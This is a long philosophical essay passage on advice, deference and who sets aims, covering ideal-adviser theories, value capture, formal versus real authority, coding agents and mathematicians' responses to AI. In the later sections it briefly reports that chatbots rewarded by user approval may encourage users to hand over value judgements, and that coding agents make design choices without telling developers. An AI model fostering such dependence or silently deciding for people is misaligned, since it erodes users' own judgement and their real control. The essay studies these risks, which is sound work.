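David Sobel's 1994 objections start from two claims about experience, according to crazy88 and a co-author on the forum LessWrong: that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. After thirty years of building boats, Ruth couldn't experience a hospital ward as a lifelong nurse would. Her ideal adviser would therefore have to live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end.

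Sobel doubts that this would work. Suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it, so the adviser might misjudge the lives she remembered. The procedure might also drive her mad. Even if it didn't, the real Ruth might seem so limited to her that she thought Ruth better off dead. Ruth would also have more than one ideal adviser, since the ideal version of her at forty-one might disagree with the one at seventy. Loeb (1995), who largely agrees with Sobel, adds that learning enough would take lifetimes.

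In a review, Norlin (1995) explains a related argument by Rosati. A person can compare licorice ice cream with peach because eating one doesn't change her tastes. But suppose she is choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness. Normally, only a sympathetic person can fully appreciate the first life and only an obtuse person the second. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so readily that she had no personality of her own with which to prefer either.

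Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He adds that her arguments apply only when the adviser must know everything. A theory based on what a person would want if she knew all that she was *capable* of knowing might survive them. Murphy (1999) likewise suggests that a theory requiring less information might avoid Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms.

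Crazy88's article proposes replacing the single adviser with a parliament. Its members would be many versions of the same person, who had started from different ages and developed along different paths, and they would vote and trade with one another. No member would need amnesia, but none would have lived all the lives, and a badly chosen parliament might produce a "vote by the mad". Crazy88 and the co-author were considering how a machine could learn what people value, so their method only had to be accurate enough, whereas Railton needed a definition that was right in every case.

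Like the machine, Ruth needs good advice rather than a definition of her good. *Against utilitarianism* discusses the thesis of Stephen Campbell, who thinks lives could be compared roughly in pairs, much as people compare flavours of ice cream. Such comparisons would be enough to make an adviser useful.

Sobel's and Rosati's objections therefore support claim (3) less than they first seem to. If nobody can compare two very different lives without bias, Ruth can't either, and a month at the yard will make her less neutral about nursing. The objections count against anyone's claim to have found the single best life for her, but they don't show that she would judge better than an adviser.

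### Whether the advice gives a person a reason

Even a correct verdict might mean nothing to the person who receives it. Norlin illustrates Rosati's argument with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her ideal adviser, a version of herself, has to feel how much this hurts them, and so must have a sympathy for them that she lacks. Learning that a more sympathetic version of herself would want her to stop may not move her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to.

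Rosati also complains that these theories identify a person with what currently motivates her, although her ideals may conflict with it. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are part of what motivates her. The adviser's view should then matter to the tactless woman if she already wishes she were kinder, but the problem remains if she has no such wish.

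Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that an informed self may recommend only what it could justify to the actual person, or at least to someone she has good reason to trust. Otherwise it is imposing on her rather than advising her. The informed self of Williams's man with the bottle of petrol can easily meet this condition, because the man doesn't want to die and could check what is in the bottle.

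Suppose a man has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and an informed version of him has tried vanilla and prefers it. Vanilla isn't a means to anything the man already wants, so Shemmer thinks the informed self can't justify recommending it. Shemmer argues that the informed self can't say that the man wants pleasure and vanilla would give him more of it, because the theory is supposed to explain pleasure and well-being in terms of desires and so can't take them for granted. Yet most people would say that vanilla is better for a man who would prefer it, so Shemmer concludes that we must give up either this intuition or the theory.

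This is a serious problem for a theory of well-being, but less of one for Ruth. She can rely on an ordinary wish to enjoy her work, because she isn't trying to define what is good for her. If she has reason to trust an adviser who says she would enjoy repairing boats, she has some reason to try it, even if none of her other desires gives her one.

Ruth still has to decide to trust her adviser. *On the limits of idealized values* argues more generally that a person's hypothetical selves can't tell her what to value unless she chooses to let them. The last decision is therefore always Ruth's, which a defender of the separation view might find encouraging. But if she leaves everything else to the adviser, she decides only whom to believe.

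### Asking people who have already done it

Ruth could ask boatbuilders about boatbuilding instead of relying on an imaginary self. In *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015), Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa argue that other people's reports can guide even the choices that L. A. Paul calls transformative, where a person can't know beforehand what the experience will be like. They point out that a person can have evidence about how good something would be for her without being able to imagine it. If nearly everyone like Ruth who tried boatbuilding was glad, she can reasonably expect to be glad too.

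Suppose Ruth talks to fifty people who left office jobs to build boats. Thirty-five rate the work 8 out of 10 and fifteen rate it 3, so the average is 6.5. She also talks to fifty people who became nurses. Forty rate nursing 7 and ten rate it 4, so the average is 6.4. She can use these averages as her expected utilities, and she can improve them by asking what the fifteen unhappy boatbuilders had in common. If most of them hated working alone, and she likes it, boatbuilding looks much better for her.

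This seems right as an answer to ignorance, but it is less helpful when the experience changes the standards people judge by. Suppose that boatbuilders on average rate boatbuilding 8 and nursing 4, while nurses rate nursing 8 and boatbuilding 4. Both groups are sincere and know their own work well. Ruth can conclude that she'd probably be happy in either trade, but she can't tell from the reports which to choose. She would also need to find people who left each trade, since those who stay are likely to think better of it.

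Other people's reports are most useful when a person's standards stay fairly steady and many similar people have made the same choice. Dave's question about the cat meets these conditions, as do many questions about houses, courses and operations. It would be foolish to insist on finding out for oneself what many others already know. Reports are less helpful with an unusual goal, such as keeping eleven particular boats at sea, because nobody else has had that goal.

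### What Hills thinks deference leaves out

Alison Hills, whose example of giving to charity on someone else's word came up at the start, thinks that this kind of reliance is especially doubtful in moral matters. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), she says that understanding why something is right or wrong involves several abilities. Suppose it would be wrong for the owner of the yard to sell a boat with a cracked keel without telling the buyer, because the buyer will trust his life to it. Someone who understands this can normally:

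1. Follow another person's explanation of why it is wrong.
2. Explain it in her own words.
3. Conclude that the sale is wrong from the fact that the buyer will trust his life to the boat.
4. Draw a similar conclusion from a similar fact, for instance about a life raft that no longer inflates.
5. Find the right explanation, when she knows only that the sale is wrong.
6. Find the right explanation in a similar case, such as that of the raft.

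A person who defers may know that the sale is wrong and still lack most of these abilities, just as someone who is told that a chess move is good may be unable to find the next one. Hills thinks these abilities matter because people need them to justify themselves to others, and because people deserve full moral credit for an action only if they do it for the reasons that make it right. She does not object to people asking for moral advice, as long as they weigh it and try to see the reasons for themselves.

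In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch defends relying on another person's moral judgement. Suppose a citizen has to decide whether to support a war. She has often supported wars that she later thought unjust, and a friend has judged such cases better. If she follows her own judgement anyway, she is more likely to help do something terrible to other people. Enoch grants that she lacks something valuable if she can't see the reasons for herself, but he doesn't think she may expose others to extra risk to gain it.

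Enoch's argument is very persuasive when a mistake would harm other people. It is weaker when Ruth is choosing how to spend her own year, since a mistake would mostly affect her. She may think it worth risking a few dull months to understand what she is doing. She might also reasonably take the adviser's word if her savings were running out and the adviser had an excellent record.

Hills and Enoch also agree on more than they seem to. Hills describes what people lack when they defer to others, and Enoch largely accepts that description but argues about when they should defer anyway. Someone could agree with Enoch about every hard case and still accept claim (3), because relying on another person's understanding, even rightly, doesn't give someone that understanding.

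### How far experts on worth resemble other experts

John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) gives a broader defence of relying on others. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors. No single author could have done the whole experiment or checked every part of it, so even the co-authors had to trust one another. Hardwig concludes that relying on experts is unavoidable and often rational. A layperson who insisted on weighing all the evidence herself would usually end up with worse beliefs.

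If that is true of particles, it might also be true of what is worth doing. But people can tell which physicists to trust because other laboratories repeat their experiments, and the machines they help design either work or don't. How Ruth could check an expert on what is worth wanting is much less clear. She could ask whether his previous clients were glad they took his advice, but following it may have changed what they were glad about.

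Some people certainly know more than Ruth does about particular things worth doing. The owner of the yard can tell a fine hull from an adequate one, and a ward sister can tell good nursing from nursing that only looks good on the chart. MacIntyre's point that outsiders judge the internal goods of a practice badly is a reason to believe each of them about their own trade and doubt them about the other's. But Ruth has to choose between boats and nursing, and each of them is an expert in only one.

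Hardwig's argument is therefore strongest for the parts of Ruth's choice that resemble physics, such as whether her knee will last or whether the yard is solvent. It gives her some reason to believe what the owner tells her about hulls, but much less reason to believe anyone who claims to know which of the two lives is better for her, unless they can also explain why.

### A flawless adviser

Suppose, though, that Ruth did have an adviser who was never wrong. In October, with her savings nearly gone, she gets two job offers. The harbour authority wants her to manage its moorings, and a charity wants her to run a workshop where apprentices repair old boats. She is too tired to look into either job, so she rings the adviser. He says, "Take the second job," and hangs up.

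He has good reasons, but Ruth doesn't know them. Within a year the harbour job will consist mostly of writing reports that nobody reads. At the workshop, people will miss her work if she stops, at least while the present manager lets the staff decide which boats to repair. The table compares what she can do next with what she could do if he had stayed on the phone for one more sentence, or if she had come to understand the jobs herself.

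| What Ruth may need to do | With only "take the second job" | With the sentence "people will miss your work there" | With her own understanding of both jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the advice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explain the choice to her brother | Only that the adviser recommended it | In outline | Yes, including what she gave up |
| Decide about a museum job that comes up in May | No, unless she rings again | She knows what to ask about | Yes, once she has learned about the museum |
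| Notice when the advice stops being true | She may notice that she is unhappy, but not why | Probably, if her work becomes pointless | Often in advance, for example when the manager gives notice |

A person can act on the verdict alone, and for some purposes needs nothing more. A passenger who is told that the lifeboat is on the left side of the ship doesn't have to understand why it is there. But the adviser's accuracy doesn't help Ruth with the other three rows. "Take the second job" was excellent advice in October, even if the manager later leaves and his replacement puts her to work on funding reports. Without knowing why the job was worth taking, she might resign after a bad week when nothing important has changed, or stay for years after the reason for being there has gone.

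One more sentence from the adviser helps Ruth a great deal because she already knows about reports that nobody reads. Grimm's example of "traffic" works for the same reason. The adviser's sentence would mean much less to a school leaver who had never done work that nobody missed.

A defender of the separation view can answer that Ruth should ring the adviser whenever something comes up. That works for the museum job but not for the new manager, because she has to know that his arrival matters before she can think of asking about it. The adviser could instead watch the workshop for her and ring when her reasons for being there had gone. But he would then be deciding when her aims needed changing, which would give him a good deal of control over them.

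After six months of running the workshop, she would probably know why it suited her, and if the adviser rang to say that he had mixed up her file with another client's, she might not care. By then the understanding behind her aim would be her own, as claim (3) requires, even though she had started on the adviser's word. The boy who learned chess for sweets did much the same. The advice does her more harm if she rings again whenever a job becomes difficult, because she then never stays anywhere long enough to find out what is good about it.

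### Value capture

People also take their idea of what matters from scores and rankings. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls one version of this "value capture". A person starts with values that are rich and subtle, or becoming so. She enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and that version takes over her reasoning about what to do. For example, someone may buy a fitness tracker to be healthy and end up caring about the daily step count.

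In value capture, a person stops caring about whatever the number leaves out, so she has no reason to complain. This differs from simply having a bad measure. A manager who pays staff for each repair may get many hasty repairs, but he can still see that they are hasty and wish they weren't. Nguyen describes value capture as outsourcing the work of spelling out one's values, which Ruth did for herself when she decided what would count as a useful year.

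Nguyen also explains why a ready-made measure is likely to fit a person badly. Large institutions need numbers that mean the same thing to people who don't know the local circumstances, so their measures leave out whatever takes local knowledge to see. Suppose the charity ranks its workshops by how many boats they repair each month. Ruth could repair four dinghies that their owners seldom use, or spend the month on one old fishing boat whose owner can't earn a living without it. Repairing the dinghies would rank her workshop higher. At first she may choose them reluctantly, to please the charity. A year later she may be proud of having the highest total on the coast, and no longer ask whether anyone needs the boats she repairs.

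Unlike the flawless adviser, the ranking wasn't designed with Ruth in mind. It is always available, so she never has to decide to consult it. Clear scores are also satisfying, in a way Nguyen compares to the pleasure of playing a game, and she can easily use them to explain to others how well she is doing. Someone with a vague idea of what she wants is likely to find all this a relief.

Some measures do improve people's values. Someone who thinks of herself as generous might learn something by adding up what she gave away last year. If the planning office had counted how many people opened each of Ruth's reports, she might have left years earlier. The count would have helped her because she wrote the reports for people to use. If she had cared only about the count, she could have raised it by sending every report to the whole county.

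## Who sets the aims when someone else does the understanding

The charity's ranking can change Ruth's aims without anyone intending it. People can also gain control over one another's aims, often when one person understands the work and another only has the right to decide about it.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A company's shareholders have formal authority over its board. But top executives may dominate the board, and those executives in turn often approve whatever projects the divisions send them. Aghion and Tirole argue that real authority depends on who has the information.

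Suppose Ruth takes the workshop job, and the charity's trustees keep the right to choose which boat the apprentices repair each winter. Economists would call the trustees the "principal" and Ruth the "agent", which here means only that she works for them. The boats on offer look alike to anyone who hasn't examined them, and at least one would be a disastrous choice. If the trustees know nothing about the boats, picking one at random is too risky, so they will approve whatever Ruth recommends, or do nothing if she recommends nothing.

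Say the trustees' favourite boat is worth B to them. Ruth's favourite is worth αB to them on average, where α is above 0 and at most 1, and is higher the better her preferences match theirs. The trustees find out what each boat is worth with probability E, and Ruth finds out with probability e. If the trustees know, they choose their own favourite. If only Ruth knows, she recommends hers and they approve it. If nobody knows, the apprentices repair nothing. Before subtracting the effort of finding out, the trustees can expect

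EB + (1 − E)eαB

Let B = 10, e = 0.9 and α = 0.6. If the trustees inform themselves one winter in five (E = 0.2), they can expect 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 6.32. They choose the boat with probability 0.2 and Ruth does with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so she picks about 78% of the boats that the workshop repairs. If the trustees never inform themselves, they can expect 5.4, and Ruth picks every boat even though they still sign every approval.

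The trustees may be sensible to let this happen. Informing themselves one winter in five gains them 0.92, and if the effort outweighs that gain, they do better to leave it to Ruth. They also gain less from learning as she improves. If she always knew the boats and her preferences matched theirs at α = 0.9, the same effort would gain them only 0.2. So people in charge of an excellent subordinate have a good reason to stop learning about the work. Aghion and Tirole add that subordinates try harder when they don't expect anyone to overrule them. If Ruth's e rose to 1 because the trustees never interfered, they could expect 6 without learning anything.

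All of this assumes that the trustees have a favourite boat, whether or not they know which it is. When they inform themselves, they find out which boat suits the tastes they already had. Free information plays the same role in Good's theorem. Aghion and Tirole treat α as fixed, and the ways they mention to change it, such as recruiting and training, change the subordinates.

This assumption conflicts with the dependence view. Trustees who have never watched a repair may have no opinion on whether a working fishing boat matters more than a pretty yacht. They might form one mainly from Ruth's reports, and after a few years they might like whatever she recommends. In the model, α would then have risen to 1.

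| | E | α | What the trustees can expect | Share of repaired boats that Ruth picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They inform themselves one winter in five | 0.2 | 0.6 | 6.32 | 78% |
| They never inform themselves | 0 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 100% |
| They never inform themselves and come to share Ruth's tastes | 0 | 1 | 9 | 100% |

By this arithmetic, the last row is the best of the three. That may be right if Ruth has taught the trustees to see what is valuable about a working boat, as the owner of the yard taught her. But they would also score 9 if they had just got used to agreeing with her. The difference would show when Ruth left and a new manager recommended yachts. Trustees who had learned from her could object, while the others would probably start to like yachts.

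### Who decides what a program is for

Software developers are now in much the same position as the trustees, because coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs with little supervision, do more and more of the work. In *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, a talk to an engineering conference, Geoffrey Litt (2026), who designs software at the company Notion, argues that developers should still understand the code so that they can take part in the work, or "understand to participate." A project takes many rounds of work with an agent, and he argues that a developer needs a rich set of concepts about the system to think of what to do with it next. The usual reason for understanding the code is to check it, but Litt thinks this reason is getting weaker because agents are getting better at checking their own work.

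The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in a 1985 essay, "Programming as Theory Building", that programmers mainly produce a theory of the program, which they carry in their heads and can't fully write down. The theory lets them explain why each part of the program is as it is and see how to meet a new demand. In one of his cases, a group had written a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, and a second group wanted to extend it. Although the second group had the full documentation and the first group's advice, it proposed patches that would have ruined the design. The first group immediately saw simpler changes that fitted the design.

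Naur's case supports the claim that understanding is hard to pass on. It is weaker evidence about aims, because the second group already knew what it wanted the compiler to do. The programmer Thorsten Ball gives an example that bears more directly on aims. While building something new, he typed a line of code that allowed for a list of connected clients, then wondered whether the program would ever need more than one at a time. He decided that it wouldn't. He writes that a coding agent will pick an answer to such a question "without telling you". Until he typed the line, Ball hadn't known there was anything to decide, so he couldn't have told an agent which answer he wanted. He was specifying what the program should do, and he did it by noticing a question while writing the code.

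People who work with these agents call the longer-term problem cognitive debt. Willison (2026) says developers take it on when their understanding drifts from how the code works. Ball quotes a passage, which Litt credits to the researcher Margaret Storey, in which developers may no longer know what the program is supposed to do, how it carries out their intentions, or how to change it. They would still have formal authority over the program, since they could tell the agent to do anything.

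Ball thinks that letting the agent decide does no harm in most projects, because most software isn't new. Plenty of people decide what software should do without reading any code. If Ruth ordered a booking system for the workshop, she could ask for owners who fish for a living to come first in the queue. She would need to understand the owners, but not how the system stores its dates. Litt's argument is strongest when someone can see what would be worth building only by working on the program itself. He and Ball both describe their own experience, and neither measures how often that happens.

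### Who decides what mathematics is for

Mathematicians have had this argument in public. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by a model that only it could use. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Computers have checked some of the proofs line by line, and OpenAI said others might contain errors. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a wrong sign and revised 14 others.

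If most of the results hold up, they are good evidence for the separation view in one respect. Mathematicians had wanted answers to many of the problems for years, and one problem, in the field of operator algebras, dates from the 1940s. Somebody else's machine may have supplied the answers without changing what anyone wanted to know.

Some mathematicians reply that their aim was understanding. Peter Scholze, who won the Fields Medal in 2018, told the University of Edinburgh months before the release that "The goal of mathematical research is human understanding of mathematics". *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) describes understanding as the product of mathematical work, and theorems and proofs as only its residue. If understanding is the goal, mathematicians can't delegate it, just as nobody can pay someone else to get fit for them. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's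 latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found one of his favourite problems among those solved, but didn't get the understanding he had wanted from a solution. He tried to read the paper and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin".

This argument depends only on what the aim is, so it requires no theory of how people form their aims. It doesn't apply to an engineer who needs a theorem to design a wing but isn't curious about the proof.

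The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which mathematicians and other scholars published in June 2026, also makes a different argument that does bear on claim (2), that people form their ends largely through understanding. It argues that mathematicians need the expert knowledge they build up "to continue to articulate new and significant research questions." The problems that OpenAI's model worked on came largely from people who had struggled with earlier ones. If machines solve such problems and nobody understands how, fewer people may be able to say what is worth asking next. The mathematician Daniel Litt (not the software designer) told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that there was a chance that human expertise in mathematics would be "totally lost".

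The questions that mathematicians study could also change while they still know plenty. In a passage that the ethics blogger Currier quotes, the declaration warns that technology companies' involvement may favour questions that suit AI methods over those that matter more for understanding. Mathematicians would still be free to study what they liked, but the money and attention would go elsewhere. OpenAI had consulted an advisory group of mathematicians about the release. According to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, the group had warned that companies with private models could outpace everyone else and alienate mathematicians from their own discipline.

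The same article reports that the Association for Human Mathematics urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and return to "a vision of science that centres human understanding." The association's members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, so they were unlikely to welcome the release whatever it contained. Mathematicians in general also have jobs and status at stake.

The mathematician Terence Tao is more hopeful. An article that Willison (2026) quotes describes Tao's idea of "big mathematics", in which large groups of people and machines divide up a problem, with people taking the creative parts and AI doing most of the technical work. That would work well if people could have the creative ideas without doing the technical work, but technical work can prompt those ideas. Ball had his idea while typing a line that an agent could have typed for him, and Mint says that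 working through a hard problem in mathematics can suggest new questions. Nobody seems to have measured how many good questions people find this way.

### What Bau and OpenAI leave to people

David Bau's essay on the work of wanting is the most thoughtful recent statement of the separation view, although he separates agency from knowledge and thinking only a little. He thinks that wanting something well has three parts. A person has to understand what her choice implies, unlike a four-year-old who eats a whole bag of sweets but doesn't want the stomach ache. She has to specify what she wants, because if she asks only for the cheapest way to get someone from Boston to Los Angeles by tomorrow, the answer is to mail the person in pieces. Afterwards she has to notice whether she got what she had in mind. Bau says that AI can help by tracing consequences that nobody would trace alone, but that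 people need to know those consequences too.

Bau does keep authority separate. A houseplant in a sense wants to grow towards the light, but nobody consults it about urban planning. He thinks AI will always be like the plant, however good it becomes at identifying goals, because its wants don't count the way people's do.

Andy Jones, who works at the AI company Anthropic, replied, "buddy _i_ am a plant growing towards the sun". He suspects that Bau and some other people have a rich inner process of wanting that he lacks, and that something much less structured produces the behaviour in him that Bau would call wanting. If Jones is right about himself, a language model might also behave as if it wants things without having that rich inner process.

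Bau answers that people's choices count because people can be harmed and have to live with the results, not because they have rich inner lives. An AI, he argues, has nothing to lose. He adds that any skill feels structureless before people learn to teach it, as office work might have felt to a nineteenth-century labourer.

The answer about having something to lose is a good reason to give people the right to decide, but it doesn't show that they will have much ability to use it. A baby has a great deal to lose and can't choose its own medicine. The answer about skill is more relevant, but it is a prediction. If teachers could train people to want well by teaching them to understand and specify their choices, that would strongly support claim (2). Jones's remark counts against that claim. He is only one person describing himself, but if most people's wants are like his, temperament supplies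 more of their ends than the word "largely" allows.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and said that "people still set our research priorities". By this account, people have formal authority over the research. To judge whether they also have real authority, we would need to know how often the staff turn down what the system suggests, and whether they can say why.

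*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) considers the extreme case of an AI that carries out every task perfectly once people have set its goals, and that by definition has no authority over those goals. People would still need to be able to state and revise goals, an ability Yao calls end-setting, which includes noticing when a measure has replaced the purpose it was supposed to serve. Yao argues that they could lose this ability without anyone noticing, because essays and reports would keep getting better while the people producing them became less able to say what they were for. Yao offers no data, but even in this scenario people are guaranteed only the authority to set goals, and they could still set them badly.

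People seem to want the right to decide. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about handing everyday tasks to AI agents. Many were happy for the agent to do most of a task as long as they stayed involved or had the final say. The paper gives the example of an invented character, Maya, who approves an email to her landlord, a flight, a cancelled subscription and a recipe with one tap each. Maya has the final say on all four, but she could easily have approved them without reading them.

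### Experiments on skill

Most experiments on delegating thought to AI measure what people can do afterwards without it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students who could use an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 scored 48% better on the practice problems than students without it, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. Students who used a version that gave hints instead of answers scored 127% better in practice, and most of the drop in exam scores disappeared.

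Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that an AI tutor can do better than good human teaching. In their experiment, 194 physics students at Harvard studied one topic at home with a carefully designed AI tutor and another in a class built around group problem-solving. They learned about twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) discusses this study and another, and concludes that neither establishes whether AI help improves or harms understanding in general. The effect seems to depend on whether the student or the machine does the thinking.

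Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library and randomly chose which of them could use an AI assistant. Anthropic reports that the developers with AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been due to chance.

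Shen and Tamkin also noticed six ways of using the assistant. Developers who used it in three of these ways kept thinking and still learned, while those who handed over the coding completely finished faster and learned least. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that this comparison is only descriptive. The developers chose how to use the assistant, so those who delegated everything might have learned less anyway. But it is plausible that delegating reduced their learning, because *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) treats effort as part of how a skill forms, and an assistant that takes over the effort would then take away some of the learning.

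These results are about skill and understanding, and bear on aims only indirectly. If Geoffrey Litt is right, someone who can't read a library's code will probably have fewer ideas about what to build with it. Kestin's students also said they felt more motivated with the tutor, but feeling motivated for an hour doesn't mean a student will take up physics. The researchers could have learned about aims by asking the students and developers a few months later what they were trying to do.

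### Evidence on aims

Carter Blair and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring aims. In their studies, a language model showed 30 people examples of a machine's behaviour and helped them work out what they preferred by discussing each one with them. A second language model then used each person's conversation to predict how they would judge new examples. Its predictions were 9% to 12% more accurate than those of a similar system without the reflective conversation.

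The language model played much the same role as the interpretive physician, who helps a patient work out her half-formed values. But the predictions may have been more accurate because the conversation uncovered preferences that people already had, because it helped them form new ones, or because it nudged them towards simpler preferences that a machine could predict more easily. To rule out the last possibility, researchers could check whether people still held the same preferences weeks later, and whether those preferences were as detailed as the ones people reached by talking to a friend.

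In the largest study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked directly for harm to people's values in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They had AI models rate each conversation for three risks: that the user would come away with false beliefs, hand over judgements about what is right or valuable, or hand over actions that ought to express their own values. On a test set, more than 95% of the models' ratings were within one step of human ratings on a four-step scale.

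Handing over value judgements counted as severe if a user did it systematically, for example by telling Claude that they trusted only its ethical guidance. This happened in between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

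Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, which would be about 270 in the whole sample. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". They found no cases of users' value judgements being distorted.

That is only partly reassuring, because the signs Sharma and colleagues looked for included regret and resentment. These can reveal a person who acted against values she still has, but are much less likely to reveal someone whose values have changed, as Ruth's did under the charity's ranking, because she has nothing to regret. Sharma and colleagues also warn that their figures are probably too low, since people who regret what they did may never return to the chatbot to say so.

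They also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Such conversations became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though the cause is uncertain. A company that trained its chatbot only on what users liked at the time might therefore encourage people to hand over their judgements. The researchers also allow that people may simply like to defer.

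Sharma and colleagues deliberately exclude most loss of skill from their definition of disempowerment. A sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars because he uses GPS hasn't lost anything that matters to his values. This makes sense for navigation, but the dependence view implies that if Ruth lost the ability to tell a sound hull from a rotten one, she would also find it harder to care about sound hulls. Testing that would require following the same people for about a year and measuring both their skills and their aims.

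### Designs meant to keep both

Geoffrey Litt has built several tools to help him understand the agents' work as it proceeds. After each change, an agent writes him an illustrated explanation that starts with the background and ends with a five-question quiz. He doesn't send code to anyone until he can pass the quiz, which slows the work to a pace he can follow. When he moved his website to a new system, he asked for a kind of video game instead of letting an agent's script do the move and glancing at the result. In the game, he carried out the move himself, one step at a time, with the old and new sites running side by side. He says this taught him about as much as doing it by hand, and much faster.

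Zhu and colleagues propose something more systematic. They want engineers to decide at the start who needs to understand what, and for which purpose, even where an AI already does the task more reliably than people could. Checking for errors is one purpose. Others are working out what to aim at, governing shared choices and satisfying curiosity. They describe five arrangements that might help:

- People practise on recorded or simulated work while the AI gets on with the real work.
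- A simpler model explains what a complicated one is doing.
- People explore what would follow from different goals before they commit to one.
- Experts and the public get different explanations that rest on the same evidence.
- When responsibility passes to a new team, the team has to show that it understands the work, and receiving the files doesn't count.

The third is the most relevant to aims. Zhu and colleagues imagine a community choosing between energy plans. At first, people want as much power as possible. They then use the same forecasts to compare a plan that meets that aim with one that gives more weight to preserving land, and some may change their minds about what they want. The plan in force changes only when whoever has the authority approves it. The trustees could likewise compare two lists of boats, one that favours owners who fish for a living and one that favours the oldest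 hulls. Seeing which boats each list leaves out might show them what they care about.

Someone has to draw up the lists, though, and Ruth is the obvious person to do it. If she leaves out a third list that she dislikes, the trustees may never think of it. Zhu and colleagues recognise this danger and say people must be able to reject every option and add their own. That is hard for people who don't yet understand the subject. Zhu and colleagues also point out a different weakness in practising alongside the AI. The real work always seems more urgent, so people can put off the learning indefinitely unless somebody is responsible for making it happen.

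Zhu and colleagues report no test of whether any of this works. They reason through two invented cases, the energy plans and a battery material, and acknowledge that people who judge their own designs tend to find what they hope to find. They suggest checking whether someone has understood a choice by asking her to explain the trade-off in an option she hasn't seen before, and to describe fairly why somebody else might choose differently. It doesn't matter whether she agrees with the final decision. The charity could run a simple version of this check by asking the trustees, one winter, to pick a boat and write down their reasons before Ruth tells them which one she would choose.
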